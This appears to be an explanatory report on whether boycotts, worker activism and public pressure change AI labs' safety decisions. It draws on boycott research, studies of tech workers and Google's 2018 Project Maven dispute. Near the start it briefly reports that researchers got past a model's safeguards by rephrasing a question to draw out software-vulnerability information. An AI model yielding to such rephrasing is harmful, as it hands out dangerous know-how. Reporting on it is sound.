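# Do boycotts, worker organizing and public pressure change AI developers' safety decisions?

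## How outside pressure could change a lab's decision, and how to tell whether it did

AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Over the past decade customers, employees and campaigners have tried to influence what these companies build, whom they sell to and how they guard against harm. They have cancelled subscriptions, signed letters, resigned, tried to form unions and protested in the street. Companies in other industries, such as oil and soft drinks, have faced this kind of pressure for much longer, and much of the theory about it comes from those industries.

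A *safety decision* is a company's choice about what to build or release, which safeguards to keep, which uses to allow, or who may check its work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made decisions of all these kinds in 2026. It released a model named Fable and chose the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers got around those safeguards by rephrasing a question to draw out information about software vulnerabilities, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). Anthropic also refused to give the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation* (Nolan, 2026). And it agreed to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a lab with access close to that of an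 employee, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus.

*Outside pressure* is any attempt to change such a decision by people who have no formal power over it: customers, staff acting together, campaigners, the public. At Anthropic, a trust and the founders hold most of the formal power. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and a company of the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees will receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters, but Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the line between insiders and outsiders is not entirely clear. Customers and the public have no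 vote. Campaigners can appeal to Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, but this gives them much less power than a vote would.

A *concession* is a change a company makes that meets all or part of a demand. A promise counts as kept only when there is evidence that the company did what it promised.

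### Exit, voice and private politics

*Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. A user who cancels a chatbot subscription exits, and so does an engineer who resigns. An engineer who signs a letter to the chief executive uses voice. Exit hurts a company, but management learns little from it, since most people who leave have no interest in improving what they left. Management can learn what is wrong through voice, which matters most where leaving is difficult or expensive. The two can reinforce each other, because a complaint has more force when the person making it could leave. A boycott combines them, because customers leave, say publicly why, and usually name the condition on which they would come back.

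The Stanford economist David Baron uses the term *private politics* for campaigns that organise exit and voice against a company without going through lawmakers or courts. In his theory, set out in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron 2001), an activist's influence comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. The company is bargaining over a threat, and an effective threat may never need to be carried out. *Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) illustrates the idea with Greenpeace and Coca-Cola. In 2000 the company's dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that Greenpeace blamed for global warming. Greenpeace could have lobbied for a ban in Australia or the United States. Instead, just before the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring, it drew up a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting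 ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

Campaigners put pressure on companies partly because law is slow or absent. According to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, many American campaign groups turned to companies when the 1970s wave of regulation began to wane. Michael Brune, then head of the Rainforest Action Network, thought such groups could create "more democracy in the marketplace than in the government".

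Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a company with a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who offer it expertise or legitimacy. In his theory, companies compete harder to work with cooperative activists when the confrontational ones pose a greater threat. If this holds for AI, a boycott might lead a lab to form a partnership with a more cooperative group, and the boycotters would get no public credit for it.

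### What a lab depends on, and who can withhold it

All of this assumes the company needs something its critics can withhold, most obviously customers' money. Baron considers makers of consumer goods the easiest targets, especially when buyers can easily switch brands, and companies that sell to other businesses much harder ones. AI labs sell to both consumers and businesses. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%, with more than 1,000 customers on contracts above $1 million a year. Mowshowitz gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If a million individual subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled, Anthropic would lose $60 million a quarter, less than half of one percent of that revenue. It would lose as much if 240 customers on contracts of $1 million a year left. A lab that earns more of its money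 from individuals is more vulnerable to a consumer boycott.

Investors' money is harder for campaigners to reach. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, so nobody could make it run out of money quickly, although it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Investors also have their own aims. Amazon had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more when, according to reports in Fortune, its researchers took their findings about Fable to the White House.

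The federal government buys AI labs' models and can keep them off the market. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In June the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw models, and Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Few boycotts could threaten a loss that large. Because the government has formal power over labs, it doesn't meet the definition of outside pressure, but it is often the most plausible rival explanation when a lab changes course.

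All of these involve reputation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that work on safety had helped to sell its models because "businesses value trust and reliability." But a reputation for caution can also reduce sales. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could do the company "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of it.

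### Why AI staff seemed to have unusual leverage

The remaining dependency is skilled staff, in which early observers placed the most hope. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with that advice and develops it into an argument about bargaining power, meaning the ability to impose losses on the other side for refusing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield borrows a framework from labour economics in which bargaining power depends on five factors.

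The first factor is the product. Large technology companies sell services that need constant maintenance, and the public uses many of them directly, so both staff disputes and bad publicity hurt. The second is production, which relied on highly skilled people whom a company could not easily replace. The third is the labour market, where such people were scarce in 2020. Estimates of the worldwide talent pool ran from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The fourth is commitment to collective action. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Only the fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few tech workers belonged to unions and non-disclosure agreements kept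 many from speaking out even after they left.

Belfield adds a second model for military work. The government, company management and staff are each *veto players*, actors who must agree before a change can happen. If labs do not build autonomous weapons now, and all three must consent before they start, a determined group of employees can block the change by withholding consent. Belfield suggests that management and government had thought they were the only two players. The model applies less well to demands that a company stop something it already does, because the company can just carry on.

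Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, examine how staff come to use this leverage. Their archive covers more than 300 collective actions by tech workers between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 25 concerned AI, and ten of those 25 protested a specific contract. In their account, a worker or in-house ethicist identifies a harm, management decides whether it counts as one, and the company then responds or does not. Workers turn to collective action when they lose at one of these steps. They claim a right to be heard on one of three grounds: that the system harms them personally, that they should have a say in how their work is used, or that they know the system better than anyone else does. The last ground matters most for safety decisions, because customers can seldom see which tests a lab skipped.

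The archive's stated limits are that it relies on news reports, mostly in English, and that seven American corporations account for 58% of the actions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the seven.

Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, object that Belfield looks mostly at features of the whole industry, such as weak unions and non-disclosure agreements, and does not convincingly explain why one campaign wins and another loses. They draw their own explanation from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who holds that workers need more power to win a concession the more the employer stands to lose by making it. Of the 150 tech worker actions on ethical issues that they classified, about half were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. On this view, letters should win small concessions, such as a statement of principles, but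 not large ones. Slowing down the development of new models would be among the largest concessions a lab could make. Anthropic's core business plan, for example, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, is to have AI carry out AI research, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

### Reasons for doubt

Much of this picture dates from before 2020, and companies have adapted since. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, argues that successes have become rarer because employers retaliate more and write contracts with customers that rule out cancellation under staff pressure. Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined somewhat. Workers could have acted less because they feared dismissal, or editors could have lost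 interest, and we can't tell which from the search. It also counted actions rather than their results, so the claim that successes have become rarer rests on comparing well-known cases. The contract clauses do suggest that companies think staff pressure could get a contract cancelled, since they would otherwise have little reason to include them.

*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with 44 organisers among American tech workers, describes jobs in the industry as increasingly precarious. Layoffs weaken the threat of resignation, because workers are less sure of finding another job and employers can replace them more easily. They may also push workers towards unions, since trying to change a company from inside looks better when quitting is riskier.

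Automation could weaken employees' leverage further, because a lab that needs fewer engineers can more easily do without those who quit. Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, according to the passages of the prospectus that Nolan quotes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* that the company's revenue per employee rose about 371% in a year. But the prospectus also lists difficulty in recruiting talent as a risk, and says the company could lose sight of its own operations as it relies on its models. The people who can still check the models' work may therefore become harder to replace.

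The employees who are hard to replace would also be few. Scarcity never protected everyone in the industry equally. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has far more bargaining power than a contractor who labels data by the task. If only a few dozen people are irreplaceable, a letter with a thousand signatures poses little threat unless some of those people have signed it, and management can try to satisfy them individually.

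### The problem of attribution

Companies rarely say why they changed course after a protest, and they have reasons not to be candid. Admitting that they gave way invites the next campaign, and a company that wanted to drop a project anyway can present the decision as respect for its staff. Several pressures also usually act at once. In 2020 Microsoft employees sent a letter asking the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that Microsoft ignored the request but banned the use of its facial recognition software the following month. The letter may have contributed to the ban, as may the mass protests against police violence then under way across the country.

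After the 2016 election, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims, an idea that Donald Trump had endorsed as a candidate. Boag and colleagues count the campaign as a success. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company to have publicly opposed a registry. Afterwards, Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others made similar commitments. The timing makes it likely that the pledge contributed to those commitments, although the companies gave up no existing business by making them. The administration never built the registry, but this is much weaker evidence that the pledge worked, because the administration may have dropped the idea for its own reasons.

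Looking only at famous cases can make outside pressure seem more or less effective than it is. The boycotts people remember are generally the ones that worked, as Baron points out, and most of the others probably failed. But some companies change their policies early to avoid becoming targets, which leaves no campaign to count. Baron compares this to the presidential veto, which shapes bills even when the president doesn't use it.

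No method removes these difficulties for a single company and a single decision. Anyone weighing a case can at least ask the same five questions each time:

1. What did people demand?
2. What did the company do?
3. How soon did it act, and what reason did it give?
4. What else was pushing it in the same direction?
5. Did the change last?

The exact demand matters because companies often grant something similar to what was asked instead, as Microsoft did in 2020. A quick response to a specific demand is better evidence that pressure worked than a gradual change towards what critics wanted, and a company's stated reason is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the company than when it flatters it. If a court, a regulator or a large customer wanted the same change, the protest may have added nothing, or it may have drawn their attention to the issue. A company that concedes only because it fears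 a backlash can reverse its decision once the fear passes. Boag and colleagues pointed out that, without legislation, the companies that stopped selling facial recognition to the police could start again.

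## What studies of boycotts in other industries found

In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an American advocacy group, called a boycott of Disney over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. Disney's sales stayed strong, but newspapers kept covering the dispute and the share price fell 3.48% below its expected level. Disney eventually announced it would promote eight Latinos to top executive posts, and the coalition ended the boycott. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) suggests that the coverage and the falling share price may have changed executives' minds.

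A boycott can reduce a company's sales, lower its share value or change its conduct. When Disney was boycotted, its share price fell and it promised to change its conduct, but it had no visible loss of sales. Most studies measure only one of these effects, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. In studying a lab's safety decisions, lost sales and share value matter mainly because they might lead the lab to change its conduct.

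### Lost sales

To work out how much a boycott cost a company, researchers have to estimate what it would have sold otherwise, and their estimates can differ widely. In early 2003, Americans angry at France's opposition to the Iraq war called for a boycott of French wine. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie analysed sales product by product and estimated that the boycott reduced them by 26% at its peak and by 13% over the six months they thought it lasted, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?* (2010).

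Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect on sales. French wine was already losing ground in the American market, and its sales jump every December and fall back after the holidays, so they would have fallen in the first weeks of the year, when the boycott began, even without it. AI labs have the opposite problem, because their user numbers have grown so fast that a lab could lose many customers to a boycott and still report growth.

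The evidence is clearer for the cottage cheese boycott that Israeli consumers organised on Facebook in 2011, after years of steep price rises. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated in *Consumers' Activism* (2017) that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Prices fell at once and were still low more than six years later. They were lower than shoppers' new sensitivity to price could explain, which suggests that the dairies also feared another backlash. This is about as good a result as a boycott can get, but the boycotters' demand was unusually simple, and any shopper could check the shelf price to see whether the companies had met it.

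Some calls for a boycott raise sales. Opponents of the boycott may organise a *buycott*, in which people buy from the company to reward it. The marketing researcher Anna Tuchman says in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* that buycotts have become more common. Tuchman, Jura Liaukonyte and Xinrong Zhu studied Goya, a maker of Latin American foods whose chief executive praised President Trump in July 2020. Critics of the company dominated social media, but its sales rose by 22%. The increase was largest in heavily Republican counties and disappeared within three weeks. They found no matching fall in heavily Democratic counties or among Goya's core Latino customers.

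Bud Light fared worse than Goya. Conservatives began boycotting the beer in April 2023, after a transgender influencer promoted it online. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu found that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years, and the gap persisted for nearly eight months. One plausible reason for the difference is that many of the people angry at Goya may never have bought its beans, while many of those angry at Bud Light had been drinking it and could switch to a very similar beer on the same shelf.

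The largest estimated loss is Tesla's. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Kenneth Gillingham, Matthew Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared Democratic and Republican counties and estimated that, without the effect of Elon Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025. That estimate covers everyone put off by Musk's politics, most of whom probably never joined an organised boycott. In April 2025 Musk told investors that he would spend much less time on government work from May. The lost sales may have contributed to that decision, but his temporary appointment was due to end at about the same time.

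Target's losses are harder to attribute. *Consumer resistance is rising in the age of Trump* (Van Dyk, 2025) describes several month-long boycotts of the retailer that were under way in March 2025 because it had abandoned its diversity programme. Target's comparable sales fell 3.8% that quarter. The company attributed the fall to the reaction to its decision, tariffs and weak consumer confidence, and said it could not reliably estimate the effect of each.

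These famous cases may not be representative of ordinary boycotts. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, said in *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research in 2017. Shoppers buy out of habit, and boycotters are often not customers in the first place, as in King's example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC. His judgement is reasonable, although his own research didn't measure sales directly.

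### Lost share value

Instead, King used an *event study*, which estimates the effect of an event from how a share price moves around its date, compared with the market. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the share's daily returns over a period before the boycott, 239 days in King's study, and work out how they usually relate to the market's. This gives two numbers: α, the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β, how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1%.
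2. On the day of the announcement, subtract the expected return from the actual one: *abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*.
3. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window. King used two days, the day of the announcement and the next.

Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. If the share instead falls by 2%, the abnormal return is −0.8%, which the researcher attributes to the boycott. This is reasonable only if nothing else happened to the company on those days, so King dropped any window that contained an earnings report, a round of layoffs or other significant company news.

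King's data covered 133 boycotts of American-traded companies between 1990 and 2005, with 189 targets in all, since some boycotts named several companies. The average abnormal return was −0.46%. A company worth $50 billion would lose $230 million in market value, which is well within the normal daily movement of a share price.

Even that average is uncertain, because individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.62 percentage points. The average was only about 1.7 standard errors below zero, which is just significant at the usual 5% level in a one-tailed test but would not be in a two-tailed one. The variation is also too large for a two-day share price movement to be used to judge a single boycott.

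The initial fall in share price depended more on the target's features than on who organised the boycott, which made no significant difference. Shares in large companies fell further, while companies with plenty of cash or a high place in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies did better. King suggests that some gained, because investors may like things the activists oppose, such as low labour costs.

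Continued press coverage appeared to do more damage. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reported that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national coverage, but the paper's own estimate is more complicated. With other variables at their averages, another day of coverage was associated with a 0.37% rise in the share price. That figure dropped by about 0.7 points for each article already published, so heavy losses came only with long-running stories. Newspapers may also write more about boycotts that are already hurting a company, since King found that a fall in the share price at the announcement was associated with slightly more coverage afterwards.

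After unions announced boycotts in the 1970s and 1980s, the target companies' shares fell but regained almost all of the loss within 15 trading days.

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known case of financial pressure. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined how markets responded to sanctions laws, shareholder pressure and companies' announcements that they were leaving South Africa. It found little discernible effect on South Africa's financial markets or on the value of companies with operations there, whose South African business was mostly small. Many companies still left. Leaving cost most of them little, which may be why they agreed to it.

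### Changes in conduct

Companies give in to boycotts more often than one would expect if boycotts usually cost them little in sales or share value. Monroe Friedman, a psychologist who catalogued 90 American boycotts from 1970 to 1980, judged that about 27% had at least partly succeeded. Friedman also documented that organizers shifted from trying to cut a company's sales to trying to get criticism of it into the news.

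King's figures are similar or somewhat higher. In the 2008 study, 53 of 144 companies (37%) conceded, according to a Kellogg School summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. For the 2011 study, the Kellogg School put the share at about 25%. Both studies drew on boycotts reported in five national newspapers over the same years, so they must have included different cases or counted them differently. A fair estimate is that between a quarter and a little over a third of companies conceded.

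*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this effect was stronger when the company's reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that managers fear for the company's reputation more than for its revenue. If so, boycotts influence companies more by publicising complaints than by reducing sales.

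The 2011 data support this up to a point. When King looked at share prices alone, companies whose shares had fallen were slightly more likely to concede. Once he accounted for the number of newspaper articles, coverage had a statistically significant effect but share prices no longer did. Boycotts backed by a politician, film star or other public figure won more concessions, and those aimed at several companies at once won fewer. Small organisations did worse than large ones.

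The main weakness of the reputation explanation is that King did not randomly assign press coverage. Reporters may write more about boycotts with a strong case, and a strong case could persuade managers even without coverage. Coverage might also have coincided with falling sales, which managers could see and King could not. Garrett's (1987) interviews for *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts* give the explanation some support, because managers heavily emphasized getting their side into the news. Several boycott leaders told Garrett that they had called a boycott only after the company ignored their complaints.

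The theory's prediction is less clear for companies that people admire. Boycotts of the most admired companies in King's sample received 4.4 times as much follow-up coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, and King advised such companies to concede early. Yet a company's rank had no significant effect on whether it conceded. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes companies with weak reputations as the most susceptible, because they already feel vulnerable. A lab with a good reputation for safety would attract more attention when criticised, but it might also feel secure enough to wait.

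All these success rates count promises. King recorded a concession when a company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised, within six months, to meet their demands. He did not check whether the company kept its promise. Disney, for example, would count as conceding once it announced the promotions, even if it never promoted anyone. The share of boycotts that changed what a company did is therefore probably lower, but these studies don't show by how much. Counting companies that changed quietly, or after the six months, would raise the share.

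### Good works instead of concessions

A company worried about its reputation can also repair it without meeting the boycotters' demand. One manager told Garrett that the company had "never before bragged about or issued press releases" on its efforts in the area boycotters complained about, but had done so since the boycott. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) tested whether this is common. They counted press releases about good works, such as donations and environmental schemes, in the six months before and the six months after each of 221 boycotts.

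Boycotted companies went from an average of 2.42 such releases to 3.37. All companies might have been issuing more of them, however, so McDonnell and King used a *difference-in-differences* comparison. They matched each boycotted company with a large one that had not been boycotted and had a similar reputation, size and number of earlier releases, then compared how the two groups changed. The matched companies went from 2.61 to about 2.41, judging by the averages in the paper. The estimated effect of being boycotted is the boycotted group's rise of 0.95 plus the matched group's fall of 0.20, or 1.15 releases. In their regressions, which also allow for each company's overall volume of press releases, boycotts increased good-works publicity by a little over half.

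The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the boycott. Matching makes this assumption more believable but can't prove it, since activists may choose companies that were about to launch a publicity drive anyway.

Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% increase in the target's publicity about its good works. In an earlier version of the study, with a smaller sample, McDonnell and King found no link between increasing this publicity and conceding; companies did one, both or neither. Those that increased it were less likely to fall in *Fortune*'s ranking over the next two years. If boycotters' leverage depends on the company's reputation, this publicity could reduce that leverage. A lab asked to drop a military contract might create an education fund instead, and its reputation might recover without any change to the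 contract.

### Wages in Indonesian factories

*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, 2010) provides much better evidence that pressure can change what companies do. In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of buying from Indonesian factories that paid very little. The paper uses factory survey data, rather than the brands' announcements, to find out what happened to wages.

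Indonesia was raising its minimum wage steeply in the same years as the campaigns, partly under pressure from the US government, so comparing wages before and after the campaigns would not have isolated their effect. Harrison and Scorse instead used a difference-in-differences method, comparing wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the industries and regions that campaigners targeted with wage growth at other plants. The minimum wage rose for everyone, so any extra growth at the targeted plants was more likely to come from the campaigns.

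Harrison and Scorse found large increases in real wages at the targeted plants. The plants also invested less and made lower profits, and the smaller ones became more likely to close, but there was no significant effect on overall employment. So the campaigns achieved a real and fairly expensive change, which is more than most boycott studies can show.

The campaigners had some advantages that critics of AI labs mostly lack. They had a clear measure in wages, which official surveyors were already recording. The brands could pass some of the cost on to suppliers. The campaigns also lasted for years and involved several organisations, so they were more like a long negotiation than a single call for a boycott.

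### How far this carries over to AI labs

King's studies included only boycotts reported in at least one of five national newspapers. Since press coverage is correlated with concessions, most unreported boycotts presumably failed. If 25% of reported boycotts succeeded, the success rate among all boycotts could still be far lower. King acknowledges the gap but considers unreported boycotts less interesting because they had little chance of disrupting anything. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of why some prominent boycotts are more disruptive than others, but an activist deciding whether to start a boycott needs to know about the failures too.

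Newspapers are an imperfect record in other ways. Garrett found 38 boycotts in press indexes but dropped three because both the company and the supposed leaders said there had been no boycott. Baron points out that some companies change early to avoid becoming targets. Newspapers leave these companies out, so their coverage misses some of the influence of boycotts.

The data are also old. The average target in King's 2011 study received less than one further newspaper article after the boycott was announced, and none received more than six. A dispute over a leading AI company can generate that many in a morning. King's estimates can't be extended to coverage on this scale, so they don't show that it must force a concession. Boycotts have also become much more frequent, and each holds attention for less time. By 2017 King was suggesting that targeted companies might do better to "wait it out".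 UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) likewise argues that each new boycott makes the others less likely to succeed.

Casual users can switch chatbots about as easily as they can switch from Bud Light to another light beer, and more easily than they can switch cars. A subscriber can cancel in a minute and find a rival of similar quality at a similar price. A boycott such as the one against ChatGPT in 2026 could therefore attract people quickly, but they could also easily return once news coverage fades, much as Goya's new customers stopped buying its products.

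Many of those who leave, however, were never paying. A free user who deletes the app takes away no subscription revenue and saves the company the cost of answering their questions. Losing free users may still hurt a lab, since some could become subscribers and labs like to show investors a growing audience, but the number of people who join a boycott is a poor guide to how much money the company loses. Some labs depend more on business customers, who are slower to switch because they have built a model into their own products, and less likely to switch over a cause. None of the sales studies above covered a company that earns most of its money from other businesses.

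Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner found that politicians returned a larger share of campaign contributions from boycotted companies, as Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* reports. They also found that these companies won fewer government contracts. A boycott could therefore cost an AI lab government revenue as well as subscriptions. But the companies they studied had not usually been boycotted for working with the government. If campaigners object to a military contract that the administration wants, officials may reward the lab for keeping it. In a follow-up study, UT News reports, boycotted companies moved to political tactics that required less disclosure and were harder to trace, so a victory for the boycotters might be "hollow or temporary".

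Event studies will be of limited use in the AI cases. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares for most of their history, and Google's parent company is so large that the effect of a dispute over one AI contract would be too small to distinguish from the daily movement of its share price. To judge whether campaigners changed anything, researchers have to look at what the companies did, which is harder to observe than a withdrawn advertisement or a price on a shelf. For example, outsiders can't see what a model is doing on a classified network.

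The demands on AI developers are also larger. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Toyota could afford both. Asking a lab to delay a model or refuse a government customer is closer to asking Toyota to stop selling one of its best-selling cars, so a success rate based largely on smaller requests probably overstates the chance that a boycott of a lab would succeed.

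## Google staff and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. The Department of Defense set it up in April 2017 because its drones were recording more footage than human analysts could watch. The first goal was software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in the project in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, and reported that Maven also let the department track people's movements to and from different places. By then the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State for about three months.

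Google had won its share of the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The arrangement hid Google's involvement, and many of its employees first heard of the project in late February 2018. About three months later, after thousands of them had objected, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

### What Google supplied

Google said publicly that it was providing open-source interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. It said the software flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Gizmodo (2018) pointed out that the military could keep using free software without a contract, so employees had little to withhold if that was all the Pentagon needed.

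Internal documents show that Google's engineers worked directly with the military on Project Maven. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes a project timeline in which a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. A week earlier, the general who helped lead Maven had met 50 members of the team at Google. The engineers kept improving the software with the military, including its user interface, and were considering harder tasks than detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

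Laura Nolan, then a senior engineer at Google in Dublin, learned of Maven in late 2017, when a colleague told her that her team would have to help with a large project. Google was going to build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, to process classified information. In an interview with Internet Health Report (2022), she also recalled plans for an interface that would let an analyst click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions. Those plans required engineers to keep working on them, which they could refuse to do.

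### Three months of protest

The news spread through an internal Google mailing list, and Gizmodo published it on 6 March. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the project at a staff meeting. Employees then wrote an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began with their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when the New York Times reported on it in early April, in an article excerpted by the think tank CNAS. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a higher total.

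In May about a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any military work, and others thought people rather than algorithms should do work that could lead to killing. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One employee said Google had promised staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but progress seemed to have stalled.

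Academics supported the employees in a letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. ICRAC is a committee of researchers that campaigns for control of military robots. The academics also wanted Google to keep the personal data it had collected out of military operations and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 700 had signed by 1 June and 1,179 by 25 June, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the kind of machine learning that Maven used.

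On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. Google would keep working on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. But it did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018).

Later in June Google published its AI Principles. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company said it would not pursue. These were technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

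The employees got part of each demand. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and ruled out weapons but not other military work. It is also unclear whether the Principles would have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling drone footage is to help analysts, even if some of their work leads to air strikes. Laura Nolan thought the surveillance pledge was weaker still, because no treaty or commonly accepted rule defines the norms it refers to. She called the pledge "the last straw" and left Google.

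### Why Google gave way

The best evidence about Google's motive is Greene's statement to staff on 1 June that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes this from Gizmodo, which attributed it to three people. An executive has little reason to invent such an awkward explanation, though Greene was talking to employees who would have liked to hear that the company had listened. The case for outside pressure is stronger here than in most disputes because no court or regulator is known to have been asking Google to stop, and the customer wanted it to continue.

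It is harder to say which part of the backlash mattered most. The petition alone did not produce the decision quickly. In May, when it had nearly 4,000 signatures, Google was still defending Maven and was thought to be a leading contender for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Employees then resigned, and Google announced its decision within weeks. This order suggests that the resignations helped, but press coverage and the academics' letter were growing at the same time.

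Some executives worried about publicity from the start. In September 2017, months before any petition, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, emailed colleagues to warn that the subject was "red meat to the media". She wanted to protect the company's image as a maker of "Humanistic AI". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, expected the news to get out eventually and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms. The emails do not show why Google dropped the contract nine months later.

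The Intercept published these emails on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. Their publication probably didn't prompt the decision, since a large company seldom makes such a decision overnight. Google had also told the New York Times earlier that week that the principles it was drafting ruled out the use of AI in weaponry, so it had settled on at least that part of its response before the article appeared.

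Fear of the press and fear of the staff are also hard to separate. The story reached reporters after employees discussed it on a mailing list, and people inside the company kept talking to journalists throughout the spring. Without them, the public backlash that Greene complained about might not have happened.

The contract was small. Greene told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. Black wrote in her email that the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, or about $10 million a year. She expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took that to be Google's future revenue, but Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. In that case, Google would have earned $125–150 million a year if it had kept the same share as in the first deal.

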